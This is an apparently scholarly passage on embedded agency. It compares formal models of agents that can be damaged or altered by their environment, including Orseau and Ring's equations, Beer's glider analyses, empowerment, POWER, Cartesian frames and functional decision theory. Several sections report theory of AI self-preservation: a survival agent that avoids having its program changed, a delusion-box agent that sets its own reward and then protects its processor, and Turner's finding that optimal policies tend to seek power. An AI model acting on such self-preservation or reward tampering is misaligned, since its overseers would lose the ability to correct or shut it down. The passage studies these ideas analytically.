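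In this second model, the program is in the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the world runs it. At each step, the agent proposes the next version of its program, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. To evaluate a plan, the agent works out what the returned program would do, whereas AIXI would assume it will choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose our robot has four steps left, and each press of the switch earns 1. It could instead pull the prop first, which earns 2, but the falling beam would replace its program with one that always waits.

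| first action | value if it assumes the best later choices | value if it predicts the returned program |
|---|---|---|
| press | 4 | 4 |
| pull the prop | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The first way of planning recommends pulling the prop, and the second recommends pressing.

Ring and Orseau also describe a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original program. In one environment, a certain action deletes the program for one step, and then the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

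An agent that seeks reward can come to behave the same way. Ring and Orseau give it a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its own inputs, including its reward. The agent sets its reward to the maximum and can then lose reward only by losing the program that operates the box. They consider a case in which the environment can replace this program only with a "simpleton" that sets the reward to 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original program is intact, so an agent that already knows its environment does whatever the survival agent would do. Such a robot would care about its processor and no longer about the lamp.

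The robot's memory is still safe in this model, because every version of the program receives the complete history as input. A magnet could not make the robot forget which switch controls the lamp.

### Moving the memory and the processor inside

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) took two further steps. The first was to make the agent *space-embedded*, which means that its memory, as well as its program, is in the environment, so a magnet can now erase the record of the switch. The agent also no longer needs separate actions and observations. An observation is a change the environment makes to the agent's memory, and the agent acts by writing to the same memory, which the environment can read.

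Because the environment has access to the agent's program, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises its program, always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

A space-embedded robot's program still runs on an outside device, so the robot keeps computing if a beam crushes its processor but leaves its memory chip intact. In the final step, the agent becomes *space-time-embedded*, and the environment computes it as well.

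| | program the environment can alter | memory the environment can alter | processor the environment can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | no | no |
| first model of 2011 | no, though the agent can | no | no |
| second model of 2011 | yes | no | no |
| space-embedded agent | yes | yes | no |
| space-time-embedded agent | yes | yes | yes |

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes that tape like any other, and the agent has no special interface with the rest of the world. The environment determines how much computing time the agent gets. The agent may be able to improve the device that computes it, or damage that device by mistake.

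### An equation without actions

Orseau and Ring define the best agent of this kind by two equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are

*best π₁ = argmax V(π₁)*, over every program *π₁* of at most *l* bits

*V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]*, summed over every possible *πₜ*

where

- *π₁* is the agent's initial program, and *πₜ* is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step *t*;
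- *ρ* gives the probability of each possible next content, given the earlier ones;
- *u* is the utility of the history so far, from 0 to 1;
- *γₜ* is the weight of step *t*, and all the weights add up to 1.

In the second equation, the value of a history is the expected utility of the next step plus the value of everything after it. AIXI's formula has a *max* at every future step, but this equation has only sums, because the environment determines what the agent's part of the world will contain next. Maximisation happens only once, at the start, to choose the initial program.

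The initial program is limited to *l* bits because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the amount of code that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may grow or shrink afterwards.

These equations do not need a special case for the agent's death. If a beam crushes the robot at step 5, then *π₅* describes wreckage, and the sum continues with whatever the wreckage turns into. Orseau and Ring also allow *πₜ* to cover the entire environment after the first step, so the utility function could count the hours the lamp is lit, including those after the robot is destroyed.

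### A heart among gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. Under these rules, a small pattern called a *glider* travels diagonally across the grid.

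In their example, the agent begins as a square of cells whose contents the programmers choose, while the cells outside may be in any state. Part of the agent contains a particular pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 otherwise. If gliders arriving from outside can destroy the heart, the best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest.

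Suppose each of the first 100 steps counts equally toward utility, and the programmers are choosing among three squares. One contains only the heart. Another contains the heart and a barrier to the north. The third contains the heart and a mechanism that detects and blocks gliders, but the mechanism breaks down after 90 steps and destroys the heart.

| surroundings | probability | heart alone | northern barrier | detecting mechanism |
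|---|---|---|---|---|
| no gliders | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| glider from the north | 0.3 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| glider from the east | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| expected steps survived | | 60 | 84 | 90 |

With these invented numbers, the square that reacts to its surroundings is best. Orseau and Ring expect the same in hard environments, where an agent may have to learn about its surroundings in sophisticated ways to protect its heart. But if the programmers were sure that no glider would come, the detecting mechanism would be the worst of the three.

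The winning pattern does not have to represent its goal. Orseau and Ring note that the utility function, which is part of the definition of *V*, need not appear in the program. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear soon after the start.

The survival of the heart is therefore a poor test of whether the agent survives. If a glider wrecked the detecting mechanism but left the heart untouched, the utility would still be 1, although nothing in the square could react to anything. The utility would drop to 0 if the glider destroyed only the heart, even though the mechanism would still work, like a robot that has lost its lamp.

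### Who makes the choice

Orseau and Ring conclude that the agent's choices result from the environment's computations on the bits of the agent's program. They write that "Genuine choice is exercised only by those processes" that define the initial program, such as its programmers. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately comes from the environment's initial conditions.

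If a robot makes no genuine choices because its environment computes its decisions, then its programmers make none either, since the environment computes their decisions too. Tracing the causes further back leads to the initial conditions, which nobody chose. So either nothing in the world makes genuine choices, or a system can make genuine choices even though its environment computes them.

A more modest interpretation is that "genuine choice" marks where the equations take a maximum. Programmers want to compare initial programs, so they leave the initial program free and let *ρ* determine the rest. In McCarthy and Hayes's terms, they have moved the cut from the robot's output to their own. Someone who wants to know what the agent could do at step 50 can put the cut there instead. This is easy in the Game of Life, because the rules determine what follows from any arrangement of cells. We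 can stop the game at step 50, change some of the agent's cells, and resume it to see whether the heart would have survived longer.

On this interpretation, the equations give the programmers options without taking any away from the robot. If they write a program that checks whether the lamp is dark and then weighs pressing against waiting, they have not decided, and may not know, whether the robot will press at eight o'clock. That depends on their program and on everything the robot has encountered since, and the weighing is one of the physical steps that produce the press. The robot has its own options, like the machine it left behind to watch the room in our earlier example.

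The robot's options end when the beam crushes its processor, although nothing in the equations marks that moment. We could still alter the wreckage by hand and calculate what would follow, but those alterations would not be the robot's options, and neither would free signals on a crushed processor's output line.

### The designer outside the world

Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach defines intelligence by reference to "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside". The designer compares all possible programs, predicts what would happen to each in the world, and places the best one there. An embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to work out how it should think. The designer's position is very close to Alexei's, except that Alexei presses buttons throughout the game and the designer makes a single move at the start.

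Orseau and Ring could answer that programmers do write initial programs, and they say their equation precisely represents the goal of people trying to build a general artificial intelligence. This fairly defends the equation as a description of that goal. To use it as a method, however, the programmers would have to know *ρ*, which stands for the universe they live in, and Orseau and Ring admit that we greatly lack insight into it. The programmers' calculations would also take place inside that universe and affect it.

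Any embedded agent faces the same difficulty when it tries to predict the consequences of its actions. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by ranking programs on how well they perform. The best program will deal with self-reference to whatever extent is useful in its environment, but this leaves open how such a program would reason.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show why that matters. They consider Orseau and Ring's framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one, but find that an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment may reason its way into putting off an important task forever. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose our robot has to press the switch once, on any day. Today it concludes that it can safely wait, because tomorrow's version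 will make sure the switch gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after. The lamp never comes on, even though every version has a working arm and an intact wire. If utility depends on the lamp, Orseau and Ring's equation gives this program a value of 0, but that does not identify which step of its reasoning to change.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter have a different complaint, about the most extreme version of the model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They grant that this version seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Any string of bits counts as an initial program, including a string of zeros. In a quiet part of the Game of Life, a heart with nothing around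 it would get the highest possible score without computing anything.

Orseau and Ring concede that their model makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions, at least for AI systems with narrow tasks, because it hides the exchange between the agent and its environment. The model's advantage in cases of damage is that it assumes too little to exclude any accident, so a beam can do anything to the robot that it can do to a table. But it treats the robot and its wreckage alike, as successive contents of the same region, and we have to decide when one has become the other. Orseau and Ring list this among the questions that their framework allows people to discuss. They think that what it means for an agent to live or die depends on where its boundary lies, but they do not propose an answer.

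### What a glider can survive

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) determines exactly which surroundings would destroy a single glider, a very simple pattern.

Beer borrows a distinction from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A thing's *organisation* is the set of relations among its parts that make it the kind of thing it is. Its *structure* is the parts and relations it currently has. A change is destructive if it ends the organisation, and nondestructive if it alters only the structure. By this standard, a robot may survive the loss of an arm with a different structure, but if it loses its processor, it loses the organisation that made it an agent.

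To apply the distinction to a glider, Beer defined one exactly, as a three-by-three pattern of cells that recurs every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. He checked all 512 possible patterns of that size and found 16 that qualify. They come in two forms, a wedge and a rocket, each of which can face in four directions and has a mirror image.

The cells that are on can keep the pattern going only if certain cells around them are off, so Beer counts those off cells as part of the glider and treats them as its boundary. Defined this way, a glider occupies 22 cells, five of which are on. Another 24 cells surround it.

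Each of those 24 cells can be on or off, so the glider's immediate surroundings can be in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 states. Beer tried every one of them on both forms, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was still there after one step.

| form | surroundings it survives | share of the total | what happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedge | 72,440 | 0.43% | 8,320 have no effect, 21,112 change its state but not its direction of travel, and 43,008 reverse it |
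| rocket | 22,496 | 0.13% | 15,456 have no effect, and 7,040 reflect its direction of travel |

Of the possible surroundings, 16,683,428 destroy the glider in either form. Whether some of the others destroy it depends on its form. For example, the 21,112 that change a wedge without altering its course would all destroy a rocket.

A glider that survives one step may also not survive the next. In another test, Beer set the surroundings once and then let the whole grid follow its own rules. Of the 72,440 initial surroundings in which a wedge survives one step, it survives two steps in only 4,458 and more than ten in 2,241. Most of the gliders that survived the first collision were destroyed by the debris.

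A glider is not an agent, so it has no options. Beer follows Maturana and Varela in calling the set of interactions a glider survives its "cognitive domain", but he acknowledges that this use of "cognitive" is controversial. His results concern the continued existence of a physical pattern, which an embedded agent needs before it can have options.

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, the follow-up by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, distinguishes two kinds of limit between life and death. An *extrinsic* limit comes from outside, as when a modeller declares a cell dead if a chemical's concentration falls too low. An *intrinsic* limit follows from the processes that keep the thing in existence. Orseau and Ring's heart sets an extrinsic limit, since the programmers decide which pattern counts. Beer and colleagues derive an intrinsic limit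 for the glider.

They start from the network of processes by which each of a glider's cells helps to produce the next arrangement. They also take in a further ring of 32 cells, because a moving glider takes over cells whose states depend on that ring. This makes 78 cells in all, whose possible arrangements fall into three groups:

- 183,360,743,800,832 contain a glider that will last at least one more step.
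- 143,876,619,822,432,256 contain a glider that will be gone at the next step.
- 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 contain no glider in the central position.

The gliders in the second group are intact, but the cells around them already ensure their destruction. They resemble Koon's dying duplicates, except that nothing in such a glider distinguishes it from one that will survive. The cells that matter to its survival change from step to step, and some lie outside it, so no fixed part of the glider plays the role of a heart.

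These counts are exact only given a definition of the glider. Beer accepts Maturana and Varela's view that observers distinguish a thing from its background. He considers three ways of counting a glider's possible states. One treats every position on the grid as a separate state, another gives the 16 states that he uses, and the third gives only two, the wedge and the rocket, because the direction a glider faces cannot be distinguished from the inside. Counting only the five cells that are on as the glider would change its boundary and therefore the totals for its surroundings. Once Beer has fixed the definition, however, the rules of the game determine which surroundings are fatal.

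Beer's definition also requires continuity. In his map of a glider's possible histories, a dead glider stays dead, although the debris of a collision can form a new one. Enthusiasts have built arrangements that appear to turn a glider or change its timing. Beer reports that every one examined so far destroys the original and produces another several steps later, so he does not count the second glider as a continuation of the first. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, by contrast, gets back its original program after a step without one, and their definition then gives it full utility again. Utility in their definition depends only on whether the program matches the original.

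## Measuring how much control is left after damage

A glider either survives a collision or doesn't, but an agent can also lose only some of its control, so a measure of how much remains would be useful. We will apply three proposals to the robot. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Cartesian frames show which facts an agent can guarantee or rule out, but they don't give a number.

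### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single quantity to explain why a bacterium benefits from sugar, a chimpanzee from social status and a person from money. They thought each of these gives its owner more options. To measure those options, they treated the agent as the sender of a message and its own sensor as the receiver, and asked how much a later sensor reading could reveal about the agent's actions. Counting the available actions would not be enough, because different actions may have the same result and the result of a given action may vary.

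If *A* is the action and *S* the reading, the information that the reading carries about the action is

*I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)*

where *H(A)* is the uncertainty about the action before the reading, in bits, and *H(A | S)* is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value that any mix of actions could give, which engineers call the capacity of the channel. For a longer horizon, *A* becomes a sequence of actions and *S* the reading after the last of them. The mix that gives the highest value is only a device for scoring the agent's situation, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out, and does not predict what the agent will do.

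*Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that when each action has only one possible result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. The intact robot can bring about two, a lit lamp and a dark one, so it has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the wire is cut or the arm is torn off, the lamp stays dark whatever the robot does, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

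These figures assume that only the lamp counts. A robot that also sees the switch still has 1 bit after someone cuts the wire. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including in the definition a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count.

Now suppose that a beam falls with probability *p*, whatever the robot does, and wrecks it before its command takes effect. There are three outcomes: lit, dark and wrecked. If the robot presses and waits equally often, *H(A)* is 1 bit. When the beam misses, the lamp reveals what the robot did and no uncertainty remains. When the beam hits, the wreckage reveals nothing and the whole bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore *p*, and

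*I(A; S) = 1 − p*

No other mix of actions does better, because choosing one action more often than the other lowers *H(A)*. At *p* = 1, the capacity is 0.

This calculation assumes that someone observes the wreck. An engineer in the corridor could, but the crushed robot cannot. Suppose the reading instead appears on a remote display that goes dark when the camera breaks. A dark display might then mean either that the robot waited or that the beam hit it, so the capacity is lower. The standard formula for such a channel, log₂(1 + (1 − *p*) · *p*^(*p*/(1 − *p*))), gives the last column of the table.

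| chance of a wreck | capacity if the wreck is a distinct outcome | capacity if the wreck looks like a dark lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

We could also count only the cases in which the robot survives to look at the lamp. The capacity would then be 1 bit for every *p* below 1, so it would not reflect the danger.

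### Capacity without anyone to use it

Klyubin and colleagues ask us to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Salge and colleagues make this precise with Pearl's interventions, and add that the agent's actual strategy doesn't limit which actions are considered. Empowerment therefore uses the same cut as McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" and has the same odd consequence. If the beam crushes the processor but spares the cable, arm and camera, the channel still has a capacity of 1 bit, although nothing is left to use it. We got 0 at *p* = 1 only because we assumed that the wreck also breaks the connection.

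*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accepts this consequence. It treats empowerment as a property of a body and its connection to its surroundings, and notes that a particular controller may achieve less than the capacity allows. This is reasonable for an engineer comparing two robot bodies, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim by Salge and colleagues that, from the standpoint of empowerment, "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death". Under this definition, a robot can lose all its empowerment through a cut wire while its processor still works, and can keep a full bit of empowerment after its processor is crushed.

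Empowerment can also fail to reflect a loss of memory. After the magnet erases the robot's record of which of a thousand switches controls the lamp, pressing the right switch would still light the lamp. The capacity is still 1 bit because the calculation includes every possible press, even the one the robot no longer knows how to pick.

A different kind of ignorance does lower the calculated empowerment. Suppose there is an even chance that an electrician has reversed the switch, so that pressing it turns the lamp off. The robot has 1 bit of empowerment under either wiring. But if we average the two wirings, the lamp is on half the time whether the robot presses or waits, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues give a general rule: empowerment calculated without knowledge of the situation is never greater than its average value with that knowledge.

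The robot may overcome this ignorance if it can look at the lamp between actions. It could press once, work out the wiring from the result and then set the lamp as it liked. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition excludes this, because it fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Philippe Capdepuy later extended empowerment to agents that respond to what they observe, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* adopts his version as the more general one.

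### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes and represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. For a state *s* and a reward function *R*, the optimal value *V\*(s, γ)* is the most reward that any policy could collect from *s* onwards, where a reward *t* steps away counts only γᵗ as much as one now. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Their measure is

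*POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]*

*E* averages over reward functions drawn from a distribution the modeller chooses. Turner and colleagues subtract *R(s)* because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose that the reward of each state is independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A wrecked robot stays in one state *w* forever, so it receives *R(w)* at every step:

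*V\*(w, γ) = R(w) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = R(w) / (1 − γ)*

*V\*(w, γ) − R(w) = γ · R(w) / (1 − γ)*

Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ leaves *R(w)*, whose average is 1/2. The wreck therefore scores 1/2 whatever the discount, even though it has no choices, because a state picked without regard to the goal still gets an average reward.

The intact robot can keep the lamp lit or dark for as long as it likes, so it chooses whichever state has the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below *x* is *x²*, which makes the average of the higher one 2/3. With *n* such states to choose from, the average is *n / (n + 1)*. The wreck has only one state, so its average is 1/2, and the robot's control raises its average reward by 1/6. If rewards ranged from −1 to 1 instead, the wreck would average 0 and the intact robot 1/3, so the zero point has no special meaning here.

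If a single accident wrecks the robot with probability *p* at the next step, and otherwise leaves it safe for good, its POWER is

*(1 − p) · 2/3 + p · 1/2 = 2/3 − p/6*

POWER depends on which goals we average over. If only being wrecked earns a reward, a wrecked robot has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by rearranging the rewards among the states. Suppose there are three states, "lit", "dark" and "wrecked", and exactly one of them earns a reward of 1. The intact robot can move between "lit" and "dark" but cannot wreck itself.

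| rewarded state | POWER of the intact robot | POWER of the wreck |
|---|---|---|
| lit | 1 | 0 |
| dark | 1 | 0 |
| wrecked | 0 | 1 |

Two of the three arrangements favour the intact robot. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options at one state include a copy of all the useful options at another, at least as many arrangements favour the first state as favour the second. They also prove that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any particular terminal state, if the agent maximises its long-run average reward and can settle in enough other states. However, "most" here refers to a count of arrangements, and designers do not choose goals by rearranging rewards at random.

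POWER has the same problem with memory as empowerment, because it assumes that the agent follows the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but we would not say that you have the power to win. So they define a second version that uses the policy the agent would actually come up with for each goal, instead of the best one.

We can use this version for the robot that forgot its switch. Suppose it gets one press, after which the lamp stays as it is. When the goal is light, the robot has to guess, and it succeeds one time in a thousand. Its score is 1/2 plus a thousandth of the gap between 1/2 and 2/3, or about 0.5002. The same version also handles the crushed processor on an intact cable, which scores 1/2 because it sends nothing whatever the goal, even though the cable, arm and lamp still work.

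### What the robot can ensure, prevent and control

A Cartesian frame needs neither probabilities nor rewards. In its table, the rows are acts and the columns are states of the environment. For any set *S* of outcomes, Garrabrant defines three relations:

- The agent can *ensure* *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S*. In symbols, there is an act *a* such that *a · e* is in *S* for every *e*.
- The agent can *prevent* *S* if some row lies entirely outside *S*.
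- The agent *controls* *S* if it can do both.

| | intact | wire cut | crushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| press | lamp lit | lamp dark | lamp dark |
| wait | lamp dark | lamp dark | lamp dark |

The robot cannot guarantee light, because neither row has a lit lamp in every column. It can guarantee darkness by waiting, but only because both accidents in the table also leave the lamp dark. If the table also included a short circuit that lit the lamp whatever the robot did, the robot could not guarantee darkness either.

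The last two columns are identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues merge identical columns, as they do identical rows. If only the lamp matters, a cut wire and a crushed robot are the same state of the environment.

If we assume that the robot and the wire are intact, we delete the other two columns. Pressing then ensures light and waiting prevents it, so the robot controls the lamp. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls this operation "assume" and describes it as a way to recover an agent's control in cases like the meteor. Even without the assumption, the robot can ensure the weaker fact that the lamp is lit if nothing is broken.

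Adding a column to the frame can take away things that the agent could ensure or prevent, however unlikely that column is, while deleting one never does. A one-in-a-billion chance that the beam will fall barely changes the robot's empowerment or its POWER, but including it as a column removes the robot's control over the lamp. The frame is therefore better suited to determining what an agent can guarantee than to measuring how much control it has left.

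Damage that has already happened changes the rows. If the arm is missing, "press" and "wait" give the same results and merge into a single row. An agent with one row can still ensure whatever that row contains, but it controls nothing, since the same row cannot lie both inside and outside *S*. We could represent a destroyed robot this way or by a table with no rows. An agent with no rows cannot ensure anything, not even what is bound to happen. The choice between one row and none resembles the earlier one between a death-state and a missing percept.

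*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also uses "observe" in an unusual sense that describes what a choice can depend on and does not require a working camera. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its acts, it has an act that gives the same result as the first when the fact holds and the same result as the second when it doesn't. In the meteor example, the agent "observes" whether the meteor strikes, although the agent does not exist if it strikes. All the agent's acts give the same result in that case, so it meets the condition trivially. A robot likewise "observes" whether it is destroyed, provided that the table records being crushed as a single outcome.

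### Acts whose effects the agent will not see

These definitions give different results for acts that destroy the agent. Suppose two props hold up the beam, and the robot has to pull one of them. Either choice is fatal because the beam crushes the robot's processor and camera, but the beam also hits the switch and lights the lamp only if the robot pulls the left prop.

The robot's empowerment is 0 when measured through its own camera, because no reading arrives after either act. Counting the missing reading as an outcome still gives 0, since it is the same outcome in both cases. Someone watching from the corridor would see the lamp either lit or dark, so the capacity measured from there is 1 bit.

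Klyubin and colleagues chose to measure empowerment by what the agent itself can perceive. In one example, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, you will never know you have this control, so they do not count it. Their later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes an undamaged robot that can push a box but has no sensor to detect where the box is, so it cannot perceive that it moved the box.

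This restriction suits their purpose, which was to find a quantity that could guide a living organism with only its own senses. It is the wrong restriction if we want to know whether an agent's last act makes a difference. However, Klyubin and colleagues allow any variable that comes after the actions to replace the sensor reading. If we use the state of the lamp an hour later, the two fatal acts give 1 bit. This measures the agent's influence on the room, whether or not the agent can perceive it.

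POWER does not refer to sensors, so it depends only on how finely the model describes the wreckage. If "wrecked with the lamp lit" and "wrecked with the lamp dark" are separate terminal states, the robot can choose the better one, and its POWER before the act is 2/3. If the model has a single "destroyed" state, the robot's POWER is 1/2 even before the act. Turner and colleagues use the finer description for the video game Pac-Man, where the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the board. The rewards that follow such a state depend on how the agent left the world.

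In a Cartesian frame, pulling the left prop ensures light and pulling the right prop prevents it. The robot therefore controls whether the lamp comes on, even though the robot will no longer exist by then.

| | intact robot | robot cut off from the lamp | choice between the two fatal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| empowerment, by the robot's camera | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| empowerment, by the later state of the lamp | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
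| POWER, one state for all wrecks | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| POWER, separate states for lit and dark wrecks | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| control of the lamp in a Cartesian frame | yes | no | yes |

The entries in the last column describe the robot before it acts. After the beam falls, the effect remains, but the robot has no choices left to measure.

### Mortality and empowerment in embodied agents

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to explain why a vulnerable agent might look after itself and others. It starts from two conditions named after phrases from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it works against the drift.

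Their proposal formally defines a *terminal state* as one from which no action leads to any other state. *Integrity* is the agent's ability to avoid such states, and *health* is the likelihood that it will keep its integrity over some period. *Vulnerability* is the extent to which changes in the agent's own parts make a terminal state more likely. A terminal state has zero empowerment because all actions there lead to the same result.

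That conclusion is correct, but the definition of a terminal state is too strict for an agent inside a larger world. After the beam crushes the robot, the lamp may still burn out and someone may sweep the floor, so the room does reach other states. Zero empowerment requires only that the robot's actions do not affect what happens next. Christov-Moore and colleagues come closer to this by defining terminality relative to the agent. Other people may be able to restore its parts, but the agent can no longer act or recover. By that standard, a robot without power is in a terminal state even if someone is on the way to restore it. However, they also describe terminal states as ones without recovery by an external reset.

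The argument for a drift towards terminal states is based on the second law of thermodynamics, according to which total entropy cannot decrease. It takes energy to keep a body in order, and it is easier to break a glass jar than to reassemble it. This is a good reason to expect an unmaintained robot to fail eventually, but it doesn't establish how fast any particular robot will fail or which failure will come first.

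Their next step is a conjecture. They suggest that greater empowerment goes with greater integrity "in expectation", because an agent with more influence has more ways to avoid death. But an agent can gain influence by taking risks. Suppose the robot can work in a safe room with one lamp, where it has 1 bit, or in a room with seven switches, each of which lights a different lamp while the robot holds it down. In the second room, its one arm could light any one of the seven lamps or leave them all dark. These eight outcomes would give it log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but a beam there has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking it at each step. If a wreck is a distinct outcome, its empowerment one step ahead is

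*0.5 × 3 = 1.5 bits*

An agent that maximised this quantity would choose the dangerous room. If the agent measured it two steps ahead, the dangerous room would give only 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 bits, and the agent would choose the safe one. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the time horizon affects behaviour and mainly have long horizons in mind. But the connection between empowerment and survival depends on the risks and the horizon, not just on the definitions.

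The claims in their title are more speculative. They argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open for a long time will need a causal model of the world that still works in new situations. It will also need to consider other agents, whose actions can widen or narrow its own future, and this may lead it to protect their options too. They report no experiment of their own, but cite earlier simulations. In one, agents that could observe a partner's needs helped the partner only if their own drives included those needs. This suggests that shared needs can produce care, but it doesn't show that a vulnerable body is enough to produce shared needs.

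Part of their argument for care depends on where an agent's boundary lies. Their abstract describes the self as "delimited by reliable control". By this definition, our robot's arm would be part of its self while the arm responds to commands, but not after the beam has torn it off. But the switch, the wire and the lamp may respond just as reliably. They would then also be part of the robot, and cutting the wire would injure it just as tearing off the arm would.

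Later in the paper, Christov-Moore and colleagues say that control is not the only basis for the boundary. They add predictive coupling, which means that an agent may treat something as an extension of itself if that thing's behaviour is easy to predict and coordinated with the agent's own. The boundary can then include other agents, but this criterion can give a different answer from control. An exact copy of the robot, receiving the same percepts in another room, would be maximally predictable even though no signal from the first robot would reach it.

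## Agents identified with an algorithm rather than a body

If the robot and its copy run the same program on the same percepts, they will do the same thing, although no signal passes between them. So far we have traced the physical effects of one body at a time and treated the copy as just another machine. In updateless and functional decision theory, a decision instead determines what the program returns, and therefore what every machine running it will do.

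### Choosing what a program returns

Updateless decision theory goes back to a 2009 post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code *S* and a string *X* that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output *Y*. To choose well, it needs to know what would follow from returning *Y* instead of some other output *Z*. Dai describes consequences of several kinds:

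- Any program that calls *S* with input *X* will receive *Y*.
- Some programs call a different routine that always gives the same output as *S*, or one that gives only the first bit of that output. The choice of *Y* makes a difference to them too.
- We can view the physical universe as a program that runs *S* as a subroutine, so the choice also has consequences for lamps and switches.

In these terms, the robot's world calls *S* in one place, and a world that also contains the copy calls it in two.

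A later version of the theory chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

*EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)*, summed over every possible history *E* of the world,

where *f* is a policy, *M(f, E)* is the probability of *E* if the algorithm implements *f*, and *U(E)* is the utility of *E*. The algorithm finds the best policy before it receives any input, and then follows it. It is "updateless" because it never drops a history from the sum, even after its observations have ruled that history out.

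*Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the central idea with the philosophical distinction between types and tokens. A page that contains the word "lamp" twice contains two tokens of one type. A causal decision theorist considers a single token by asking what would happen if this one robot pressed its switch, whereas a functional decision theorist asks what would happen if the program returned "press", and so imagines every instance of the program pressing.

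### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know they reason the same way.

| | twin cooperates | twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

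A causal decision theorist defects because her action has no effect on her twin, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. A functional decision theorist expects the same reasoning to reach the same conclusion in both rooms. She therefore compares $1,000,000 each with $1,000 each, and cooperates.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains why adding the shared decision function to the causal theorist's causal model does not help her. She evaluates her act by intervening on it, which cuts it off from the function and leaves her twin's act unchanged. The functional theorist intervenes on the function itself. Choosing a policy instead of a single act isn't enough either, according to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), because in a physical model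 the agent's policy does not cause the twin's.

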